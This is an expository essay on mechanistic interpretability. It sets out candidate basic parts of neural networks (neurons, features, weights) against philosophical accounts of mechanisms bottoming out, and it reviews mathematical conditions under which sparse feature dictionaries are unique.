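# Where mechanistic explanation of neural networks bottoms out

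## Neurons, features and weights as candidate parts of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers divide a network into components, work out what each one does, and show how they combine to produce a behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right form of a verb. This kind of explanation describes a mechanism, which is a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Every such explanation ends with parts that are taken as given rather than divided further, which philosophers of science call bottoming out. An explanation of a clock might bottom out in gears and springs. Researchers disagree about where explanations of neural networks bottom out, and about whether the network itself determines the answer.

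In one sense, the lowest level of explanation is already available. A neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying an input by them, adding up the results and applying a few simple functions. Anyone with the file can read every weight and rerun every step. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "straightforward explanation" for a trace of every operation that leads from an input x to the output y. The trace is exact and amounts to a formal proof that the network returns y for x, but it is far too long for anyone to learn from.

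Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers have a complete description of an image-recognition network and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They argued that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a comparably short list of rules for Go, and they suspected that networks trained on complicated tasks might not have one either.

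Every network can be broken down into arithmetic operations, but this explains almost nothing. A functional bottom would be a level of parts that each do an identifiable job in producing the network's behaviour and cannot be divided into smaller parts with jobs of their own. It is an open question whether networks have such a level. The main candidates for its parts are neurons, features and pieces of the weights.

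### Neurons

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer turns each word or word fragment of its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list that the network computes at one layer for one input is an activation. Each layer adds its own results to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers read. Part of a layer (attention) moves information between words. Another part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one word position at a time and computes

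MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where h is the incoming activation, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one entry of the list that σ produces.

Neurons are good candidates for the parts of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the neuron axes matter to the computation because the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately, whereas nothing in the residual stream singles out one axis over another. Early interpretability work also had a precedent for this in neuroscience, the "neuron doctrine", which holds that the single neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system.

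Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they take large values for unrelated concepts. Changing those values alters the model's behaviour on each concept, so such a neuron has no single function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of unsolved questions, describes dividing a network into neurons, attention heads or layers as the naive approach.

Work from 2026 has softened that verdict. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a hundred MLP neurons suffice to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together, based on running ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B. One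 group has six neurons, spread over six layers, which make the model follow the article "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. When the researchers switched off these six, the model's next-word probabilities shifted by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means no change. When they kept the six and four "always on" neurons but switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, the median shift was 0.053.

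Removing any one of the six does almost nothing, however, because their contributions are redundant. If there is a part here, it is the group, which is not specified in the network's architecture. Such groups also leave most behaviour unexplained. They accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and for the contributions of twelve or more layers on 3.3%.

### Features and superposition

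The usual alternative to the neuron is the feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Sometimes it means a property of the input, such as "mentions tennis", and sometimes the thing inside the network that represents that property. Here, "feature" means the property, and "feature direction" means the direction in activation space that represents it.

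The linear representation hypothesis connects the two. It holds that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M, or for short f(x) = Az(x).

Here f(x) is the activation for input x, the columns a₁ to a_M of the table A are the feature directions, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate z(x) with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final. A few entries would be positive (tennis, each player's name, a championship match, England, a decisive win), and the many others, such as cats and algebraic geometry, would be zero. A list with at most K nonzero entries is K-sparse, and the hypothesis in this form requires z(x) to be sparse for every input.

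Sparsity matters because there are probably many more features than dimensions. In superposition, a network stores more features than an activation has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, two features in a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. A result of 1 means that only the first is present, and −1 means only the second. A result of 0 is read as neither, which is wrong when both are present. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, this error occurs only once in ten thousand inputs. A ReLU decoder recovers both features nearly perfectly once they are rare, but a purely linear decoder never captures more than half of the variation in either.

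Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store them all so that a linear decoder can recover each one. With a nonlinear decoder, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width of the layer, so we can't infer from a network's width how many parts to look for.

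Garg and colleagues also showed that a feature may have two directions, one that writes it into an activation and one that reads it out. Suppose the feature "cat" writes (1, 0) and "happy" writes (1, 1). These directions overlap heavily, yet the dot product of the activation with (1, −1) depends only on "cat", and the dot product with (0, 1) depends only on "happy". "The direction of a feature" could therefore mean either its write direction or its read direction.

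Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features each align with one neuron and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, though the feature directions are still perpendicular. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They find good support for a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, on which some concepts correspond to directions, and substantial evidence against the strong form, on which all do. If the strong form is false, no list of directions could be a complete list of a network's parts.

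### How a sparse autoencoder searches for features

Researchers can observe f(x) but neither A nor z(x), so they have to estimate both. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Each dictionary entry, together with its activation, is called a latent, whether or not it matches a real feature of the network.

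An SAE works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation h and computes the latent values z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions in those amounts: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following sum small over a large collection of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of latents, where S(z) is often the sum of their values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents.

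A dictionary of three directions in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, shows what the method can do and how it errs. The directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions with ReLU and no bias terms, and λ is 0.1.

- The activation (2, 0) contains the first feature at strength 2. Multiplying it by each direction gives 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns (2, 0), so the error is zero and the total cost is 0.2.
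- The activation (1.5, 0.87) contains the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. The encoder now gets 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and keeps only the first. The decoder returns (1.5, 0), with an error of about 0.75 and a total cost of about 0.9. The correct latents (2, 1 and 0) would have cost 0.3, but this encoder misses them.

In practice the encoder and decoder learn separate weights, and the dictionaries are far larger. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studies one layer of the small language model GPT-2 using SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, of which about 35 to 44 are active on an average input. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and larger dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting.

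The training objective does not refer to the network's true features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that if reconstruction were the only goal, any reversible remixing of the latents would score equally well. One solution might have separate latents for speech and music, while another might blend them. Sparsity rules out some solutions but does not guarantee that only one remains.

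### Weights

An SAE describes what a layer contains, not what the network does with it. A transcoder, a sparse dictionary-based replacement that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, comes closer to describing the computation. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) cut MLP layers down to their most active neurons and added a small learned correction. These layers reproduced the original output less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to those of the intact model. Some of what transcoders learn therefore has no bearing on behaviour, and a property that researchers can read from an activation but that the network never uses is not part of any mechanism.

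Some researchers look for a network's parts in its weights, because the weights stay fixed after training and all the computation uses them. Activations change with every input, and a dictionary of features depends on the texts used to build it. These researchers try to split the weights into parameter components, which add up to the full weights and are each meant to do one job. The remixing problem arises here too, because the weights can be split into sums in infinitely many ways, so researchers need a further rule to choose one.

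### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues define what a successful search would find. A set of parts is canonical if it is unique (no rival set does equally well), complete (it leaves out nothing needed) and atomic (no part divides into simpler parts of the same kind). Each condition can fail while the other two hold. Their example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes illustrates two of these cases.

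The nine combinations of colour and shape, such as "blue square" and "red circle", are not atomic, because "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square". Yet a list of the combinations describes every coloured shape, and it is the only list that does so with a single part per input.

A list of indivisible parts can be incomplete. Suppose triangles are so rare in the data that every search returns the same five parts, three colours and two shapes. None of the five divides further, but the list can't describe a triangle.

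The set of directions that describes a layer's activations may not be unique. If the activations are two numbers that vary freely, with no sparsity, a horizontal and a vertical direction can reconstruct every activation, and so can the two diagonals. Each direction in one pair is a mixture of the two in the other, so neither pair is simpler.

The nine-part list matters most for SAEs, because the sparsity term penalises one active latent less than two. Peng and colleagues describe a pressure in the other direction. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save effort by coining the word "sidewalktree". But to mention a tree standing alone, they would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, and two separate words would have served better. Which pressure is stronger depends on the size of the dictionary and how freely the features combine in the data.

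The three conditions call for different observations.

| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against | Main kinds of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | A proof that only one dictionary fits, under assumptions that real networks meet; independent searches that return the same parts | Searches that differ only in their random starting point, fit equally well and return different parts | Mathematical theorems; repeated searches |
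| Complete | Larger dictionaries that add no new information | Latents from a larger dictionary that improve a smaller one's reconstructions | Enlarged dictionaries |
| Atomic | Attempts at division that yield nothing simpler | A latent that researchers can rebuild from several simpler, reusable ones | Division of single features |

A search for a network's parts may fail because of the tool used, even if the parts exist. Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units, but they were uncertain whether such units exist. Decomposing the weights offers a partial check, because it looks for parts without using an SAE.

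Williams and colleagues question the more basic assumption that a network has one correct decomposition. They observe that researchers treat feature splitting as a problem because of this assumption. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without assuming that a living thing has only one correct decomposition.

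## What philosophers of mechanism mean by bottoming out

Philosophers of science took the idea of bottoming out from how biologists explain things. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) uses "entities" for the parts of a mechanism, such as membranes and molecules, and "activities" for what those parts do, such as binding, bending and opening. The paper became the best-known statement of the "new mechanism", a school of philosophy that studies explanation through the explanations scientists actually give.

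### Where biologists stop

The paper's main example is depolarisation, a rise in voltage inside a nerve cell that leads it to release chemical signals to the next cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. The cell's membrane contains sodium channels, proteins that can open a pore. A spreading depolarisation repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped piece of the protein, which turns and opens the pore. Hairpin-shaped pieces then move into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in, and the voltage climbs to a peak of about +50 millivolts.

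Mechanisms like this one are nested. The opening of the channel is a component of depolarisation, which is a component of chemical signalling between neurons, which is in turn a component of most larger mechanisms in the central nervous system. The channel itself consists of atoms joined by chemical bonds, which quantum mechanics describes. Molecular biologists seldom go that far. They end their explanations with components that a scientist, research group or field accepts as "relatively fundamental", as Machamer and colleagues put it.

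On this account, bottoming out is relative to what a scientist wants to explain. A neurobiologist who studies the behaviour of whole animals stops at different entities and activities from one who studies the molecules in nerve cells. For each, a description of still lower levels would be irrelevant. Where they stop also depends on their training, because scientists learn to work at or around particular levels.

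For molecular biology and molecular neurobiology, Machamer and colleagues said what the bottom consists of. The entities are large molecules, smaller molecules and ions. The activities fall into four kinds:

- Geometrico-mechanical activities include fitting, turning, colliding and pushing. The turning of the corkscrew in the sodium channel is one.
- Electro-chemical activities are attracting, repelling, bonding and breaking, as when amino acids form strong bonds in a protein.
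- Energetic activities have their source in thermodynamics. A substance diffuses across a membrane, for instance, because its concentration differs on the two sides.
- Electro-magnetic activities appear only occasionally, in explanations of how nerves conduct impulses or how some marine species navigate.

Stopping at one of these activities is different from not knowing what comes next. Machamer and colleagues call a description a "sketch" when it contains black boxes, which are gaps that biologists can't yet fill with a specific entity or activity. A biologist who stops at a chemical bond leaves no such gap, because the field already regards bonds as unproblematic.

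The level at which a field's explanations stop may change, and so may the kinds of activity they rely on. In 1954 James Watson adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow to explain how cells put amino acids in the right order when they build a protein. Watson proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes, each fitting one kind of amino acid. This explanation was easy to understand but wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and biologists found that this RNA was very similar in species whose DNA was very different, so its holes could hardly account for such different proteins. The eventual explanation replaced fitting with hydrogen bonding, an electrochemical activity, between two other kinds of RNA.

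Evidence can force a field to change its basic activities. Even so, Machamer and colleagues held that no logical account explains why these four kinds of activity are privileged. What scientists find intelligible depends on the history of their discipline and probably also on human senses, since people know pushing, pulling and turning from their own bodies.

### Levels and near-decomposability

In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver say that one thing is at a lower level than another only if the first is a component of the second, meaning a part whose activity contributes to what the whole does. A sodium channel is at a lower level than the neuron it belongs to. It makes no sense to ask whether a hippocampus (a part of the brain) is at a higher or lower level than a horse, because neither is a component of the other and they are not components of one mechanism.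 Povich and Craver reject the picture that talk of a lowest level suggests, in which all molecules are at one level and all cells at another. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed a scheme of this kind in 1958, with six levels that ran from elementary particles to societies.

"The same level" has little meaning on this view. Two things can be at the same level only if both are components of one mechanism and neither is a component of the other, and even then Povich and Craver attach no deep significance to this. Stars and starfish both have parts within parts, but their levels do not correspond. The question of a lowest level therefore has to be asked about a particular mechanism, and we can find out how many levels that mechanism has only by investigating it.

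Some mechanisms have no levels between the whole and its simplest parts. Povich and Craver give the example of a regular network of simple nodes, where no group of nodes forms a unit of its own. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, made a similar observation about diamonds, which divide directly into an indefinitely large number of carbon atoms.

Simon also gave a reason to expect intermediate levels in most complex systems. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

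Suppose that each attempt to add a part has a probability p of interruption. The average number of attempts needed to complete an assembly of n parts is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

If p is 0.01, Tempus, with n = 1,000, needs about 2.3 million attempts per watch. Hora, with n = 10, needs about 10.6 attempts per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch, which makes him roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's figure was 4,000, too high by a factor of two. Nancy Lynch pointed out the error, according to MIT study questions on the paper.

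The moral is that complex systems have time to evolve only if they can form from stable intermediate units. Critics have objected that evolution does not assemble organisms one component at a time. Povich and Craver reply that the argument survives in a more general form: a system with fairly independent components is more stable because one component can be damaged or repaired without disturbing the others.

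Simon calls this kind of organisation near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact more strongly with one another than with components of other parts. He illustrates this with a building whose outer walls are perfectly insulated. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If one room has two equal cubicles at 30 and 10 degrees, and the room next door has two at 16 and 12, then after a few hours the first room is close to 20 degrees throughout and the second is close to 14. Over several days both approach 17.

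In the short run, each room settles down almost independently of the other. In the long run, one room affects the other only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens. Someone explaining the slow change can treat the rooms as basic parts and lose almost nothing by ignoring the cubicles.

How many units a system has depends on how weak an interaction must be before it counts as a boundary. In chemistry, this choice is fairly easy because the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together are much stronger than hydrogen bonds, at about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole compared with about 10. A cut-off just below the covalent bonds divides matter into molecules, and moderate changes to the cut-off make little difference. If bond strengths were spread evenly, every cut-off would give a different set of units and none would stand out.

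Early in the paper, Simon asked what justifies scientists in routinely treating very complicated things as elementary, as some astronomers do with galaxies and some biologists do with cells. His answer was near-decomposability. Scientists can treat a unit as elementary when its inner details affect other units only in aggregate. For example, someone studying relations between two nations need not follow every dealing between a citizen of one and a citizen of the other.

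Simon acknowledged that people may find hierarchies everywhere because they fail to notice and understand other kinds of system, which would weaken the evidence for all this. The watchmaker argument gave him reason to think that the world really does contain many hierarchies and that this is at least half the explanation, but he left the question open.

### Three different claims

The phrase "explanations bottom out" can express any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

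The pragmatic claim is that an explanation stops where it has served the interests of the people who want it, and one checks this claim by studying scientists. Machamer and colleagues made the claim about biology and expressly set aside questions about what ultimately exists.

The structural claim is that an explanation stops where the system's causal organisation no longer divides into distinct parts. Simon's rooms and molecules are distinct parts in this sense, and a structural bottom would be a set of parts with no further parts inside them. One checks this claim by studying the system, and the answer does not depend on anyone's curiosity.

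According to the metaphysical claim, reality as a whole has a lowest level, whose members have no parts at all.

A biologist who stops at chemical bonds has reached a pragmatic bottom, though physicists can go further. Someone who thinks matter is infinitely divisible can still accept that every explanation ends somewhere. Even careful writers like Povich and Craver put two kinds of limit side by side when they write that decomposition may continue until we run out of "either relevant or practically salient decompositions". Running out of relevant decompositions is a fact about the mechanism, while salience depends on the investigator.

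Apart from the question of when to stop, human purposes also matter because a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and people choose the phenomenon. Kuhlmann and Glennan (2014), in *On the relation between quantum mechanical and neo-mechanistic ontologies and explanatory strategies*, give the example of a primate's limbs. An explanation of their range of motion involves bones, muscles and ligaments. An explanation of how the animal coordinates them involves sensory and motor neurons, whose boundaries cut across those of the other parts. Both sets of parts are real whichever question people ask, and the question only determines which parts are relevant.

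Kuhlmann and Glennan accept what Machamer and colleagues observed about scientific practice, but point out that it leaves open the metaphysical question of whether there is a fundamental level. They consider atomism, on which basic objects interact in ways that no further mechanism explains, and the alternative that there are mechanisms all the way down. They see no compelling argument for a fundamental level, but they also doubt that mechanisms could continue forever in their familiar form.

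Their reason comes from quantum mechanics. An ordinary mechanism needs separate parts that have definite properties and act on one another locally. Quantum objects often lack definite positions, and they can become entangled, so a complete description of each object's state still leaves out facts about the pair. Below a certain level, there may be no separate parts to describe.

Decoherence theory explains why larger things still behave as ordinary mechanisms require. A large object constantly interacts with its surroundings and becomes entangled with them. The quantum effects spread into the environment and become too small to detect in the object itself, so for practical purposes the object has a definite position and properties. Kuhlmann and Glennan conclude that there is a "fundamental classical level", below which there are no classical mechanisms.

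This is a structural claim about where division into separate parts fails, and it would hold whether or not something more basic lies underneath. Povich and Craver note that the bottom's position varies from one phenomenon to another, because decoherence is a local process. Mechanistic explanation need not end there, since Kuhlmann and Glennan think a looser notion of mechanism can explain some quantum phenomena, such as laser light.

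### Causes at the bottom

For Stuart Glennan, one of the founders of the new mechanism, bottoming out concerns causation as well as explanation. He defines causation in terms of mechanisms, so that one event causes another if a mechanism connects them. But a mechanism consists of parts that interact, and interaction is a kind of causation. Each interaction must therefore rest on a smaller mechanism, whose parts also interact, and so on.

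*Mechanist Explanation*, a critique of the new mechanism, presses this "bottoming out problem" with the example of a float valve. Rising water in a tank lifts a float, and a lever attached to the float closes the valve. We can explain how the water pushes the float by describing how smaller parts interact, and explain those interactions in the same way, until we reach the fundamental laws of physics. The laws of electromagnetism, for example, describe fields, which do not divide into parts that anyone could manipulate separately. If interactions at this level are not causal, causation at higher levels has no basis. If they are causal, some causation exists without a mechanism, and Glennan's theory is not true of all causation.

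Glennan's early reply was that how two events are connected is a separate question from how the parts of the connecting mechanism are connected. Someone who explains why the water stops rising does not have to explain why water exerts pressure. This point is conceded in the critique, since explanations have to stop somewhere, and a description of a float valve can explain how it works without covering electromagnetism. The reply is a defense of the pragmatic claim, but it does not help a theory of what causation consists of, because people's interests cannot determine where such a theory stops.

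In *The New Mechanical Philosophy* (2017), Glennan considers three ways the chain could continue or end. Craver's review of the book lists them as mechanisms all the way down, fundamental causes that rest on no mechanism, and a world of non-causal laws with no causation at the bottom. All three concern what exists at the lowest level, if there is one, so they belong with the metaphysical claim. Glennan rejects all three and returns to decoherence, which is meant to supply separate, interacting objects at the lowest classical level.

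Craver doubts that this structural answer is enough to resolve the metaphysical difficulty. He leaves it to philosophers of physics to judge whether objects that emerge in this way are distinct enough to cause things. Problems also arise at much higher levels. In the lac operon, a bacterial mechanism, a molecule disables an inhibitor and thereby allows the cell to make a protein. The disabled inhibitor then does nothing to the DNA, so no continuous chain of activity leads from the molecule to the protein. Glennan suggests treating the whole arrangement as a black box that produces the protein. Craver objects that "treating as" describes how people think about a thing, while Glennan's theory is supposed to describe the thing itself.

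*Mechanist Explanation* has a different remedy, which is to base causation on laws. A law counts as causal if it contains a rate of change over time:

dx/dt = C₁ + C₂ + …

The left-hand side of the equation is the effect, a change in some quantity x, and the terms on the right are its causes. Newton's second law has this form, with forces as the causes, and so do laws about chemical reactions and predator and prey populations. On this view, there can be causes at the bottom level with no smaller mechanisms beneath them. The view gives up Glennan's central idea, that mechanisms explain what causation is. A philosopher who wants mechanisms only for explaining things can easily do without that idea.

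### Which parts, and how far down?

Franklin-Hall (2016) raises a harder challenge to the pragmatic claim in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. If some mechanistic explanations are better than others, philosophers should be able to say why, and reporting where scientists stop does not explain why.

Franklin-Hall compares four models of why a neuron releases neurotransmitters when, and only when, it is exposed to them. The textbook model follows the signal through receptors, channels, ions and membranes. A second includes a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the signal but has no effect on it. A third divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next, and the fourth describes every atom.

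The vibration model treats a correlation as a cause. The quarter-neuron and atom models describe real causes and real parts, and both trace the steps from input to output, but no biologist would offer them. Ruling out the quarter-neuron model requires solving what Franklin-Hall calls the carving problem, and ruling out the atom model requires an account of levels and of where to stop.

Franklin-Hall finds that quarter-neurons meet the tests new mechanists have proposed for a genuine component. Scientists can detect a quarter-neuron's properties with several independent instruments, and can manipulate it to affect something else. It exists in healthy cells under normal conditions, and its ability to pass on the signal is about as stable as the neuron's behaviour. Requiring the greatest possible stability would not help, because that test would favour basic physical particles. Biologists prefer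 to explain neurons with proteins, even though proteins fall apart outside a narrow range of acidity.

Craver's test of mutual manipulability has the same problem. A part passes if changing it can change the behaviour of the whole, and setting the whole in motion can change the behaviour of the part. Both are true of a quarter-neuron. Povich and Craver regard passing the test as sufficient for being a component, so a quarter-neuron would count as one. They acknowledge that the test misses some components, such as the walls around the pistons in a car engine, which stay the same while the engine runs.

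One could abandon such tests and say that the right parts are those that competent scientists accept. Franklin-Hall reads Machamer and colleagues' remark about "relatively fundamental" components as hinting at this pragmatic view, and dismisses it as science reporting. The view resembles the cynic's definition of a species as whatever taxonomists recognise as one. Franklin-Hall's criticism is fair if the view is meant to show which explanations are good, but it doesn't count against the view as a description of how scientists behave.

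Near-decomposability offers the best answer to the carving problem, though it is not among the tests Franklin-Hall examines. Povich and Craver say that nearly decomposable mechanisms divide most naturally at the interfaces between components. The boundary between two quarter-neurons is not such an interface, because ions and voltage changes cross it as easily as they cross any other section of the cell, and moving it slightly would make no difference. By contrast, strong covalent bonds hold a channel protein's chain of amino acids together, while mostly weaker forces connect it to the surrounding membrane. Near-decomposability therefore gives a reason to prefer proteins that does not depend on what biologists happen to accept. But it works only for nearly decomposable systems, and in a mechanism without intermediate units it would identify no components above the simplest parts.

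This answer doesn't rule out the atom-by-atom model, since atoms are excellent units by Simon's standard. New mechanists usually say that a good explanation goes down one level, to the mechanism's immediate components, and leaves the inner workings of those components to other explanations. Franklin-Hall objects that nobody can identify the immediate components without first knowing which parts count as components. She also raises what she calls the stop problem. If opening a black box improves an explanation, opening the boxes inside it should improve the explanation further. Someone who thinks the best explanations go down to fundamental physics can accept everything that Machamer and colleagues observed, and say that biologists stop at molecules because no human mind could follow the complete explanation, even though it would be better.

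Povich and Craver's argument about causes supplies a reply. Suppose a voltage spike leads a neuron to release neurotransmitters. The release would still have happened if a different arrangement of ions and channels had made up a spike of the same voltage. Since the exact arrangement made no difference, listing the ion positions would add nothing relevant to an explanation of the release. If the question is instead why the channel admits sodium, the arrangement of charges inside the pore does matter, and the explanation has to include it. Once people have chosen a question, facts about the neuron determine how much detail the answer needs.

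Franklin-Hall thinks the mechanists' most promising response to the stop problem is to appeal to difference-making, but she argues against it in a separate article. In her own example, the state of a quarter-neuron also makes a difference to whether the cell releases neurotransmitters, so mechanists can use difference-making to decide which details to leave out only after they have settled in some other way what the parts are.

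## Mathematical results on when a set of basic features is unique

It may be possible to determine what a network's parts are without appealing to anyone's interests. If each activation is a sum of a few directions, mathematicians can prove that under certain conditions only one set of directions fits. Two researchers who both reconstructed the activations perfectly this way would then have to find the same features.

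Uniqueness can fail in two ways. There may be several ways to build the same activation from a known dictionary, and if the dictionary is unknown, several dictionaries may fit the same activations. The classical results concern a known dictionary, and results about unknown dictionaries build on them.

### Overlapping directions

Even when an activation contains at most two features, it may not determine which two. For example, if the possible feature directions lie in a plane at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, the activation (1.37, 1.37) could be the sum of the two inner directions, (0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.87), each at strength 1, or the two outer directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 1.37.

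This can happen only if some directions can cancel one another. Suppose two different combinations of at most K features give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero. If no such combination exists, every K-sparse sum is unique. Mathematicians call the smallest number of directions that can cancel the "spark" of the dictionary. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, give the condition as spark > 2K. In the plane, any three directions can cancel, so the spark is 3 and the condition fails when K = 2.

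According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), an SAE that keeps only its K largest latents meets this condition if it uses exactly K of them and has no reconstruction error. SAEs trained on language models leave some error, so researchers need another way to check the condition. Testing every set of 2K directions is impractical for a large dictionary, but the coherence condition requires comparing directions only two at a time, which is easy.

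The coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest overlap between any two of its directions, where the overlap is the size of their dot product and every direction has length 1. Every K-sparse sum is unique if

μ < 1/(2K − 1).

*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives a short proof, which is essentially as follows. Suppose some combination of at most 2K directions adds up to zero, and scale it so that its largest coefficient is 1. The other directions, at most 2K − 1 of them, must completely cancel the direction with that coefficient. Each has a coefficient of at most 1 and an overlap with that direction of at most μ, so together they can cancel at most (2K − 1)μ of it. They therefore can't cancel it completely if (2K − 1)μ is less than 1.

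The condition is very strict. If 50 features can be active at once, μ must be below 1/99, or about 0.0101. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√2304, or 0.021, which is already twice the limit. But μ is the largest overlap between any two features, not the typical one. Among 65,536 random directions, the number in the SAE that Miller and colleagues used, the largest overlap is about 0.13. At that value, uniqueness is guaranteed only if at most 4 features can be active at once.

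Choosing the directions carefully would help, but not enough. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, cite a lower limit on coherence called the Welch bound: m directions in d dimensions must have

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this is about 0.0205, so even a perfect arrangement would guarantee uniqueness only up to K = 24. No arrangement could meet the condition for K = 50. The guaranteed K grows roughly with the square root of the width, so doubling K requires a network about four times as wide.

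A dictionary that fails the coherence test may still give unique answers, because passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" because a single pair of nearly parallel directions determines its value. High coherence also does not prevent a network from using its features. Garg and colleagues showed that a network can read out features whose write directions overlap heavily.

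Barez and colleagues nevertheless think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, because their features are correlated. They think several sparse combinations may therefore fit the same activation. One response is to change the network. Miller and colleagues trained an SAE with a penalty on overlaps between its directions, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and adjusted the model to work with it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall noticeably. When they replaced the latent for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer. The features of the adjusted network are easier to identify, but this doesn't show whether the original network's features were unique.

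### Restricted isometry

The coherence proof allows for all the overlaps adding up in the same direction. With 99 other directions, each overlapping a given direction by 0.021, the total could reach 2.1, more than enough to cancel that direction. If the overlaps had random signs, most would offset one another and the total would typically be about 0.2. A milder condition accounts for this by applying to whole combinations of directions instead of pairs.

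The restricted isometry condition requires sparse combinations to keep roughly the length one would expect from their coefficients. For a dictionary D and a small number δ,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

must hold for every sufficiently sparse list of coefficients z. If this is true for every 2K-sparse list, with δ below 1, then K-sparse sums are unique, because the difference between two K-sparse lists can't shrink to nothing. The condition also provides stability, which the spark condition alone does not: a small error in an activation leads to only a small error in the feature strengths. Random directions are likely to satisfy the condition once the number of dimensions is on the order of K log(M/K), where M is the number of features. The coherence condition needs a number of dimensions that grows with K².

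Nobody can check restricted isometry in full for a realistic dictionary. With 4,096 directions and K = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions to test. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed testing only the combinations that arise in the data. They require the isometry condition to hold for the set of features active on either of two inputs.

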